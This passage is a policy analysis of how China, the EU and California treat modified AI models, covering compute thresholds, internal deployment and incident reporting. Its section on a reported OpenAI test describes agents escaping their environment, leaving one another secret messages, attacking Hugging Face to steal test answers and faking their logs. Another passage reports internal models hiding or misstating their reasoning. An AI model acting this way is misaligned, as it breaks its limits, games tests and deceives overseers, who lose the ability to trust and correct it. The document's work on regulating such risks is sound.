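Even if officials establish that Composer 2 was built from Kimi K2.5, they still have to decide who is responsible for it. Moonshot can document how it trained Kimi, but only Cursor can document the training that turned Kimi into Composer 2. If the law treats Cursor as an ordinary customer, nobody has to document that later training. But if the law treats everyone who adjusts a model as a developer, the electricity supplier behind Ask Elly has to complete much the same paperwork as Moonshot.

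There is no natural place to draw the line. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the European Commission's research service, found no "objective and meaningful" point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. China, the EU and California use three different tests:

| | China | EU | California |
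|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Does the product directly call a filed model? | Did the modification use more than a third of the original's training compute? | Did training, including later fine-tuning, use more than 10^26 operations? |
| Legal form | Regulator's notices | Non-binding guidelines | Statute |
| Ask Elly | Probably needs full filing | No developer's duties | No developer's duties |
| Composer 2 | Needs full filing if offered to the public in mainland China | Cursor probably has a developer's duties | Depends on Kimi K2.5's training compute |

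### China: calling a model or changing it

China requires only registration, rather than a full filing, for public services that "directly call" a filed model through an API or other means. The national regulator's notices and the Guangzhou guide both use this wording. A company that fine-tunes a model no longer calls the version that the developer filed, so by elimination it needs a full filing.

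This reading is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the word "directly", and officials don't appear to have published a rule on fine-tuning. Past filings give it some support. Trivium China suspected that many models in the register were lightly fine-tuned copies, and these were filed under their own names.

The answer is less clear when a company downloads a filed open-weight model and runs it unchanged on its own servers. The company could argue that it is calling the filed model by "other means". Officials could reply that the developer no longer filters or monitors the answers, so the company is offering a new service. Companies that host a model themselves should generally expect to need a full filing, but a careful one would ask its local office first. Fine-tuning through the developer's own API is similarly unclear, because the developer still runs the model but the customer has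 changed it.

The main advantage of China's test is that it requires no measurement. An official can ask whether the product uses the filed model unmodified and check the answer against the API contract. The test also catches small but dangerous changes to the weights.

But it treats very different companies alike. Ask Elly's supplier might fine-tune its model in an afternoon and then need the same 2,000 test questions as a company that spent months training a model from scratch. A company that connects an unmodified filed model to email and payment systems can stay in registration, although those connections may change what the product can do far more than fine-tuning on the supplier's transcripts would. Local officials still see a list of the connected tools.

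### The EU's one-third rule

The EU AI Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap. A modifier becomes the model's "provider", the Act's word for the responsible developer, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since those changes are hard to measure, the guidelines use compute as an indicator:

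compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

For many large language models, the guidelines estimate training compute as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the ratio of the modifier's compute to the original developer's depends only on the number of tokens each used. In the simplest case, a modifier therefore crosses the threshold if it trains the model on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

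Suppose Ask Elly's model has 30 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The original training then took about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the threshold is 9 × 10^23 FLOP. If the supplier trains the model on 500 million tokens of customer transcripts for three passes, it uses about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP. It would have to do more than 3,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

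The Commission set the threshold high on purpose. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* pointed out that many European businesses modify existing models, and said those making small changes "should not be unduly burdened". The guidelines make the threshold relative because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed number would have penalised companies for starting from a larger model.

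The choice of one third has less support. The Commission expects a modification this large to change the model significantly and to use enough new data to raise new copyright questions. It cites no experiments showing that a model changes more at 35% than at 25%.

Only outside companies can cross the threshold. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that any further training by the original developer, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer could double its own model's training compute and the Commission would still treat the result as the same model, though the developer would have to update the documentation. This makes sense for assigning duties, because the developer already has them, but it is less helpful to a regulator who wants to know which version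 a product uses.

When a company fine-tunes a model through an API, it may also be unclear who modified the model. The guidelines leave this to be decided case by case and suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor. A customer that never holds the weights might therefore not count as the modifier, however much training it pays for.

### When the original compute is unknown

Training compute is among the things developers disclose least, so a modifier may not know what a third of it is. If the modifier can't reasonably know or estimate the figure, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold:

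- If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

The substitute threshold is usually much stricter. In the Ask Elly example, it would be 27 times lower than the normal one, though the supplier would still be far below it. A company that does more training than the supplier could take on a developer's duties only because the original developer kept a number secret. Modifiers therefore have a reason to demand the number, but a small customer has little power to insist.

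Modifiers can often estimate the original model's training compute if its weights are open, because the number of parameters is public and developers sometimes publish the amount of training data. The guidelines accept estimates within 30%. This margin matters near the threshold. A modifier that calculates its share as 30% of the original compute could have used 43% if the original compute was 30% lower than estimated.

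### What a modifier then has to do

A modifier that becomes a provider doesn't have to reconstruct the original developer's work. Its duties cover only the modification:

- It documents its changes and new training data for the AI Office and national authorities, which can ask to see the documents.
- It gives information about the changes to companies that build the modified model into their own products.
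- It adopts a copyright policy for the data it used and publishes a summary of that data.
- If it is based outside the EU, it appoints a representative there.

A company that modifies a model and publishes its version under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from some of these duties, just as an original developer can. A company that keeps its version private does not qualify, even if the model it modified was open.

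The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The guidelines presume that the modified model has it too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the extra duties for such models. The Commission reasons that the original developer couldn't have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks.

A company can also become the provider of a model it hasn't modified. If a foreign developer first releases a model outside the EU and clearly forbids its use inside the EU, the guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market as its provider. The company's duties would presumably also cover the original training, which it may know almost nothing about. Ask Elly's supplier should read its model's licence carefully, even though its fine-tuning is far too small to make it a provider.

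A change in a product's purpose can also create new duties, as the think tank CERRE explains in its report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The credit-scoring version of Ask Elly would be an example. The one-third rule would not detect such a change because it measures only training.

### Composer 2 under the one-third rule

During the controversy over Composer 2, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the model's total compute came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. The EU rule depends on the ratio between these two amounts.

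Kimi's original training accounts for a quarter of the total compute and Cursor's own training for the rest, so Cursor used three times as much compute as the original training. The EU threshold is a third of the original training compute, so Cursor used nine times the threshold.

"About a quarter" is a rough figure, but the conclusion holds without a precise one. A modifier crosses the threshold when its own training makes up more than a quarter of the total, and Cursor's made up about three quarters. Moonshot also described Cursor's work as continued pretraining and "high-compute RL training" in its congratulatory message, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog.

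Cursor may not have counted compute as the Commission does. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model's many attempts at each task can take a lot of compute, and the guidelines don't make clear whether all of it counts. The guidelines exclude evaluations and failed experiments, which Cursor may have included. But the Commission would have to exclude nearly 90% of Cursor's figure to bring it below the threshold.

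Cursor modified Kimi more heavily for its next model, Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. Cursor confirms that it started from the same version of Kimi. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the total compute. If so, Cursor used 5.7 times the compute used to train the original model, or 17 times the threshold.

The rule applies only if Composer 2 was on the EU market. Customers used it through Cursor's coding tool, and the guidelines count a model as on the market when a company offers it to Europeans inside an app, even if the company doesn't release the weights.

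Composer 2 would also have to be a general-purpose model. The guidelines treat code as a kind of text, so Composer 2 passes the basic test if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. Cursor would have difficulty showing that writing software is a narrow task, like transcribing speech or playing chess, which the guidelines exclude. A coding assistant has to follow instructions in ordinary language and deal with whatever subject a program is about.

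If the rule did apply, Cursor had a developer's duties from the day it launched Composer 2 in March 2026, although the Commission could not enforce them until August. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation of the Act. Cursor could challenge that interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

Cursor might have had the duties for systemic risk when Moonshot didn't. Under the guidelines, the compute counted toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold includes what was used to train any existing weights a model started from. Composer 2's total was about four times Kimi's, so if Kimi's training had used more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, Composer 2 would pass the threshold even if Kimi itself was well below it.

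Cursor, whose product is now called Grok Build, is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division. It will then be a model developer in the ordinary sense, so the problem of assigning responsibility for modified models may no longer apply to it.

### California: adding up the training

California's SB 53 sets a fixed threshold for frontier models of more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the definition Counsel Stack reproduces. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

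California's definition closes a loophole by counting the main training run and later training together. Otherwise, a developer could stop its main run at 9 × 10^25 operations, add 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, and claim that neither stage had reached the threshold. Under California's definition, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

The law is less clear about models that one company trains and another modifies. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. This most naturally means that a modifier counts only its own compute. But the threshold also counts "the original training run", and the law doesn't specify whose run it must be. If a modifier had to include the original developer's compute, a business that briefly fine-tuned a frontier model would become a frontier developer.

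Legislators probably did not want that. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the law as an attempt to cover the largest developers without burdening smaller companies. Even under the broad reading, a small company that modifies a model would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold, so most of the law would not apply to it.

The natural reading also leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 8 × 10^25 more. The finished model took 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train, but neither company reached 10^26, so California's law covers neither. The EU's rule would cover the modifier because it used as much compute as the original developer.

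The EU's rule has the opposite weakness. If a company adds 1.2 × 10^26 operations to a model trained with 5 × 10^26, California would count it as a frontier developer. The addition is only 24% of the original compute, so the company would stay below the EU's indicative threshold of one third, even though it had used 12 times the compute at which the EU presumes that a whole model has systemic risk. The EU's rule would cover this company if the original compute were secret, because the much lower substitute threshold would apply. Setting the threshold at a third of the original compute or a fixed amount, whichever was lower, would avoid this result.

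Amendments to the California bill removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers it covered, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. The state's technology department now only makes annual recommendations, so the legislature itself will have to fix any problems with which developers are covered.

### What compute thresholds miss

Small changes can weaken a model's safeguards, so the amount of compute a modification uses is a poor guide to its danger. Williams and colleagues therefore combine compute with other signs of risk, such as whether the modifier knowingly altered a safeguard.

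Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing the behaviour of the original and modified models directly. A tester could give both models the same tests and compare what each can do. Comparing their answers question by question would also reveal changes that don't show up in an average score. For example, two models might each get 80% of the answers right but fail on different questions.

Testing of this kind takes time and money, so Pacchiardi and colleagues would also allow substitutes such as compute, the amount of new data or the method of fine-tuning. They want experiments to establish how well each substitute predicts a change in behaviour, and they leave policymakers to decide how much change is enough to count as a new model. They doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee how far a given amount of fine-tuning can alter a model. A developer therefore can't approve all small modifications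 in advance and be confident that they are harmless.

Another problem is that many small modifications can add up. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute to train a model. A second company adds 30 units and publishes the result. A third adds 39, and a fourth adds 51:

| Company | Compute added | Share of the model it started from | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | 100 | – | 100 |
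| First modifier | 30 | 30% | 130 |
| Second modifier | 39 | 30% | 169 |
| Third modifier | 51 | 30% | 220 |

By the end of the chain, modifiers have supplied more than half of the compute, but none has crossed the one-third threshold if each compares its work with the model it received. The guidelines don't specify whether "the original model" means that model or the first one in the chain. If it means the first one, the second and third modifiers would both exceed the threshold. The guidelines also don't specify whether a company has to add up the compute from several rounds of fine-tuning. The Commission could settle both points in a sentence or two, and should, because a company could otherwise avoid the rule by splitting its training into stages.

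Some methods involve almost no training. For example, a company can merge two models by averaging their weights, which takes very little compute. The guidelines count the compute used to produce both sets of weights in the merged model's systemic-risk test, but don't specify whether it also counts toward the one-third threshold.

Most chains of modified models probably never come near the threshold, because fine-tuning usually takes little compute. The Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that few modifications would meet its criterion at first. But there are many modifiers, and even Hugging Face's count of more than 900,000 models excludes those that companies keep private, such as Composer 2 and the fine-tuned model behind Ask Elly.

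No authority could supervise that many modifiers as if they were developers, which is a good reason to keep the threshold for a developer's duties high. But it doesn't justify having no record of the modifiers below that threshold. If modifiers had to keep the simple records that Williams and colleagues suggest, officials could trace a chain of modified models one link at a time. They would need the records most when a flaw in the first model had passed through several modifiers, none of them large enough to count as a developer.

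### Has the Commission revised its guidelines?

The one-third rule still appears to stand as the European Commission published it on 18 July 2025. The Commission's web page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentioned no revision in April 2026, and in August the Commission was still offering the original text for download. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two different dates in 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models, which might suggest a new version. But it describes the criteria of the 2025 text, and one of its dates is exactly a year after the original.

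The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 also left the question to the guidelines, so the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. It has said it will review the guidelines when experience or technology makes that necessary, and it expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute.

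## What oversight of public-facing services misses

China's internet regulator normally examines a model only if someone offers it to the public in mainland China, no matter how much training a company has added to it. Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes all other development and use, so officials may never see sales to businesses, use inside companies and government, services offered only abroad, open-weight models that people run privately, or models that a developer keeps for itself.

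### Who counts as the public in China

In 2024 National Technical Committee 260 defined a generative AI service as one offered "to the public within the People's Republic of China". In official usage that phrase leaves out Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so a chatbot offered only in Hong Kong would not need a filing.

It is not always clear who counts as "the public". A company that offers its model through an API counts as a provider, and many API customers are businesses. Many products fall somewhere between an API that any company can sign up for, which looks public, and a system built for one bank, which does not. People in the industry told Bit Wise that officials interpreted the term broadly and might include some products meant only for business customers. The deep synthesis rules can also require a company to file even if it only supplies the technology behind a service. Officials therefore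 probably see more of the business market than Article 2 suggests, though the evidence is anecdotal and dates from 2024.

36Kr's estimate from the same year gives a rough idea of how many models were outside the system. If about 45% of China's 305 models had been filed, more than 100 of the unfiled models must have come from outside academic institutions. The estimate is too old to describe China today. It also counts models, not users, so an abandoned experiment counts as much as a model that thousands of companies rely on.

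### Sales to businesses

Suppose a developer sells insurers a model that drafts decisions on claims. Policyholders receive the decision by letter and never use the model themselves, but a flaw in it could harm them more than bad advice from a public chatbot. If the developer has filed the model with the internet regulator for a consumer app, the regulator knows about the model but not about the insurers using it. If the developer sells only to businesses, the regulator may not know about either.

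Bit Wise suggested that the lighter rules for business products might lead some Chinese companies to focus on business customers. If so, the filing rules themselves would move some AI use out of officials' sight.

The insurers' supervisor could close this gap most easily, by asking each insurer which models it uses and for what. But many business customers, such as recruitment agencies, have no supervisor that knows them as well as a bank's supervisor knows the bank. For them, officials would need either a general register of deployers or a rule requiring developers to keep a list of their business customers and hand it over on request.

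### Use inside companies and government

Suppose the electricity supplier behind Ask Elly gives its staff a second tool, built on the same fine-tuned model, that recommends which customers to disconnect for unpaid bills. In China, Ask Elly would need a filing but this tool would not, because the public cannot use it. Yet a family that wrongly loses its electricity suffers more than one that gets a misquoted bill.

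The EU AI Act's high-risk rules avoid this problem because they depend on what a system does, not who can use it. They cover a tool that ranks job applicants even if only the personnel department uses it. But the rules apply only to listed uses, and disconnecting customers isn't clearly one of them.

Companies could instead keep an internal record of the models they use for decisions about people and show it to a regulator on request. Officials would not have to read it until something went wrong. Peking University keeps a similar record for campus projects.

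Governments are harder to oversee, because the state would have to report on itself. California's SB 53, for example, defines catastrophic risk in a way that excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. Public auditors who answer to the legislature could keep a record of the models agencies use, with a secret section for the police and the armed forces.

### Services offered only abroad

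A Chinese company that launches a product only in other countries does not need to file it in China. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch overseas first while waiting for approval there. Foreign users would then find any serious flaw before Chinese officials had tested the product.

The country where the users live could apply its own rules. The EU AI Act covers a company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It can also apply when people in the EU use the output of a system that runs elsewhere. Many smaller countries have no such law and little power over a foreign developer.

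The developer's home country could protect those users by making the duty depend on training a model or releasing it to anyone, wherever the customers are. California partly does this, because its duties depend on training a large enough model and giving any third party access to it. New York's law requires a connection with the state, but developing the model there is enough.

### Open-weight models that people run privately

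Once someone has downloaded a model, a regulator of public-facing services has no reason to notice what they do with it, whether the user is a clinic summarising its notes or a gang writing fraudulent emails. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that "the genie is out of the bottle", because countless models are free to download and many come from overseas.

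Governments could require everyone who runs a model to register, but they could enforce this only by inspecting private computers, and a criminal gang would not register anyway. The last practical opportunity for oversight is before the developer publishes the weights. SB 53 applies at this point for the largest models because it defines deployment to include giving others a model to copy or modify, so developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release the weights. Smaller open models, which are easier to run at home, fall below the law's threshold.

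### Models a developer keeps for itself

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system already does real work for the company, unlike one still in development.

Developers have long used models before releasing them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo also cites the research group METR, which found in early 2026 that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their best public ones.

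The difference now seems to be larger. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. The sources are anonymous, but some of the models' abilities are public knowledge. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

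Staff and outside researchers are debating whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only internally. Some would also stop training new ones. Keeping a model internal would prevent criminals from buying access to it, but a regulator that oversees only public-facing services would then have no view of a model that the company's own staff considered too dangerous to release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

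Some people favour a compromise in which companies keep the model private but sell products that use it, such as tools for science or mathematics. A rule like China's filed-model rule would again cover the model if those products were open to the public, but not if the company sold them only to selected laboratories.

### Why internal use can be riskier

Companies often put fewer safeguards on the models their own staff use than on those they offer customers. Kwon and Casper explain that researchers often use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to do things a customer's chatbot normally can't, such as read and change the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

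Companies also use internal models to help make the models that the public will use later. Pistillo's example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google built on its Gemini models. Google reported that AlphaEvolve had improved its data centres, its chip design and the training of its AI models, including the ones AlphaEvolve runs on. If an internal system introduced a subtle flaw into its successor's training, officials who tested the successor's answers might not find it.

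Companies that use customers' products can at least complain to a supplier, and journalists and academics can test anything on sale. An internal system has none of these outside observers. Its developer may not see everything either. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it.

### The Hugging Face incident and the reporting rules

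OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 began in an internal test. OpenAI was evaluating two models, the released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one it called "even more capable" (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). According to Mission Local, agents used a software flaw to reach the internet and left one another secret messages on a message board. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, and they faked parts of their activity logs.

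A regulator that oversaw only public services would have had no reason to be watching. But California's law does cover internal use, and at a hearing on 10 August an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

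- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

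The agents' false log entries come closest to the fourth kind. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Officials could reasonably think that stealing test answers fell far short of that threshold. A critic could reply that agents that could escape, cooperate and hide what they had done had demonstrated the kind of risk the law is meant to catch.

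California therefore depended on what OpenAI chose to disclose. The company let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate, but only allowed them to examine activity from 26 June to 13 July. It had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide what to report after such events, as well as when and how.

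OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Wiener believes that SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the attack. The bill would also have required annual outside audits, which might have found the weakness in the test environment before the attack.

The EU did receive a notification. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack under the Act, but that future incidents may not be reportable. The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident has to be. An incident known as RubyGems has already exposed this uncertainty. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv in September that OpenAI had sent no formal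 report about it, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company.

Even when an incident is reported, it may not be investigated. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent outside investigation after an incident.

### What California and New York require

Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, but California and New York also require information about internal use in advance, in nearly identical terms. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased weights, and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or deciding to "use it extensively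 internally".

The developer must then send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The California Department of Technology directs developers to submit these summaries to the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. Only officials with a specific need may read them, and the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law.

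These two laws deal more directly with internal use than any others in force, but they leave much to the developer's judgment. Neither defines "extensively", so a company could use a model for months before deciding that the word applied. The developer also sets the criteria for when a changed model needs a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it might be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to meet the company's criteria.

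The quarterly document is also only a summary, and officials don't automatically receive the test results behind it. Neither law sets up an independent check. California does ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain safety staff who report concerns. Large developers must give those staff an anonymous way to report and monthly updates on the company's response. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's act when they examined it in January 2026, before the final amendments.

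Because of the revenue threshold, a company that spent billions training a model purely for its own research, and sold nothing, might not have to send either state a quarterly summary. The $1 billion spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested would cover such a company.

California lawmakers aren't sure how well the rules work even for the companies they do cover. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

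The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy ask a developer for its code, training data and weights. But the main penalty is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. The ban wouldn't affect a developer that never released its model. Kwon and Casper add that officials can't request documents about a model until they know it exists.

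### Does the EU AI Act reach a model that never goes on the market?

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system into service, including by supplying it "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose AI models, however, its article on scope mentions only placing them on the market. A developer could therefore argue that a model it never sells is never on the market, so none of a model developer's duties apply to it.

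Pistillo's main answer relies on Recital 97, one of the introductory passages that explain the Act's articles. The argument has four steps:

1. A model is of little use inside a company until the developer connects it to tools, data and computing power, which makes it part of an AI system.
2. When the developer makes that system available to its own staff in the EU, it puts the system into service.
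3. Under Recital 97, if a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
4. The developer's duties therefore apply, even though no customer has ever used the model.

Pistillo also considers a broader reading, in which using a model anywhere in one's own business counts as placing it on the market. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give this some support, because their examples include a model used for internal processes. But Pistillo doubts this reading because it would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

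Several passages in the Act favour the developer. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act also exempts systems and models built and used solely for scientific research. Recital 97 exempts a model used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

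Developers with the most capable models would have trouble meeting that last condition. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. If an unreleased model wrote much of a commercial chatbot's code, its work would look essential to the chatbot. Kwon and Casper also argue that speeding up the development of commercial models is not purely scientific research. The case for covering a model used in daily work is therefore fairly strong, but a model that a few researchers try out for a week is probably exempt.

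But the argument depends on a recital, which doesn't bind courts as an article does, and it applies most clearly to use inside the EU. An American developer could, for example, give an internal model only to its staff in California. The Act might still apply if European colleagues used research the model produced, but this is unsettled too, and Pistillo calls the whole matter an open question.

How much the AI Office learns about an internal model depends on whether the model counts as being on the market. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must submit a detailed report on a model with systemic risk when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper explain that if an internal model doesn't count as on the market, the Office mainly gets a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, along with any reports of serious incidents.

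### Why regulators start with the public

Chinese regulators have good reasons to concentrate on services that anyone can use. When a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice or upsets a vulnerable teenager, it usually does so through a public service, and one flaw can affect millions of people within a day. These services are also easier to oversee. Users complain, researchers run tests and competitors look for faults, so officials learn a lot without having to demand information.

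Extending the same rules to every private use would take far more work and be more intrusive. Officials would have to process forms about a hospital's meeting notes, a law firm's searches and a student's experiments. The register would reveal confidential business, and inspectors could check it only by entering offices and homes. Kwon and Casper also warn that a badly drawn line could burden legitimate research.

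Nobody can calculate what share of the total risk lies in models that no public service uses. The known incidents are a poor sample, because an accident inside a company usually becomes public only if it affects an outsider or the company discloses it. But the likely harms of these models differ from those of public services. Fraud, bad advice and offensive content mostly reach people through products, and China's filing tests are designed to catch many of them. A developer could lose control of a model, or a foreign government could steal its weights, before any product exists. The most capable models would probably do the most damage in those cases, and developers now keep some of these models to themselves.

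This is a good argument for extending oversight to the few companies that develop such models, but not for requiring every office that uses a chatbot to register.

### What cloud hosts could report

The Carnegie Endowment notes that SB 1047 would have imposed know-your-customer rules on cloud companies. Such rules require a business to verify its customers' identities, as banks do. SB 53 left these rules out.

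Hosts could help with several of the gaps, because they see computing whether or not the public can use the service it runs. They might notice a company running an open-weight model on thousands of rented chips for business customers or users abroad. They wouldn't notice a model running on a laptop, or be able to tell the disconnection tool from the electricity supplier's ordinary computing.

Hosts are less useful for overseeing the most advanced internal models. Google develops Gemini and runs its own cloud, so a host's report on Gemini would come from Google itself. Where the developer and host are separate companies, the host's records could help officials check what the developer tells them. If a developer reported only light internal use of a new model, but its bills showed tens of thousands of chips running a model day and night with no customers, officials would have good reason to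 ask what the chips were being used for.

### Direct duties on developers

Only the developer can reliably tell officials that an internal model exists. New York could ask each company that files a disclosure statement to list confidentially the models above the 10^26 threshold that its staff use, and the date they began using each one.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers disclose what their internal models can do, how the company uses them, which safeguards it applies and how it makes decisions about them. They intend this framework for both public documents and private reports under laws such as SB 53. The public versions would have to omit some details, because a detailed account of a secret model's hacking skills would be useful to thieves and competitors.

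Reports should also be triggered by changes in what a model can do, rather than by fixed dates. Under the EU's code of practice, giving a model more tools, or more computing power while it runs, can already be a reason to update its report. A law could apply similar triggers to internal use by requiring a developer to report before letting a model change the company's code or start training runs. This would be easier to check than whether a model is used "extensively", because there would be records of the permissions it was given.

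Officials would still rely on the company's word unless someone checked it. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear power, where the US regulator keeps inspectors at the plants with live access to monitoring data, and to medicines, where companies must submit trial plans before they sell anything. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so permanent inspectors would be affordable. The inspectors would need to read the systems' logs themselves and compare them with independent records, since the agents at OpenAI had falsified some of theirs. After an incident, inspectors would also need the power to choose which weeks to examine.

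## Whether rules on deployers make the underlying models safer

Rules on deployers put pressure on developers only indirectly, if at all, whereas inspectors can do so directly. A bank that has to meet a safety standard might refuse to buy a careless developer's model, and the developer might improve the model to keep the customer. Or the developer might do less to make the model safe, because it knows the bank now has to fix the problems itself.

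In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used game theory to work out when a developer does less to make its model safe. They found that a weak safety rule covering only the companies that build on a model can make the finished products less safe than having no rule. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in July 2026.

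### The game

The game has a developer, which trains a general-purpose AI model, and a "specialist", which adapts it to a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. Both can spend money on performance and on safety, and a product with more of either earns more revenue. The moves come in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the finished product, or both.
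2. The developer brings its model to a chosen level of performance and safety, or drops out.
3. The specialist improves the model further, or drops out.
4. The two companies share the revenue.

If either company drops out, both earn nothing. Each wants to maximise its own profit, and the developer can predict how the specialist will respond.

The paper's first version includes a simpler game in which safety is the only quality that matters. The profits are:

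developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here β₀ is the safety of the developer's model and β₁ is the safety of the finished product. Each unit of safety brings in revenue r, and the developer's share is δ. The numbers c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Costs grow with the square of safety, so each improvement costs more than the last. The regulator can require β₀ to be at least θ_G and β₁ to be at least θ_D.

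In the full game, revenue also depends on performance, and each company's costs include an extra term that determines whether work on safety makes performance cheaper or more expensive.

### A worked example

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each company adds safety until a further improvement would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. Each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5. Each company earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

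Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.49, a level it already exceeds. The developer can then spend nothing on safety, because the specialist has to bring the product up to 0.49 by itself. The developer's profit rises to 0.245. The specialist's falls to 0.245 − 0.49², or about 0.005, which is just enough to keep it in business. The product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

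A lower minimum can reduce safety more. The developer gains by spending nothing whenever half the minimum exceeds the 0.1875 it earned before, which is true of any minimum above 0.375. With a minimum of 0.38, the product's safety falls by about a quarter.

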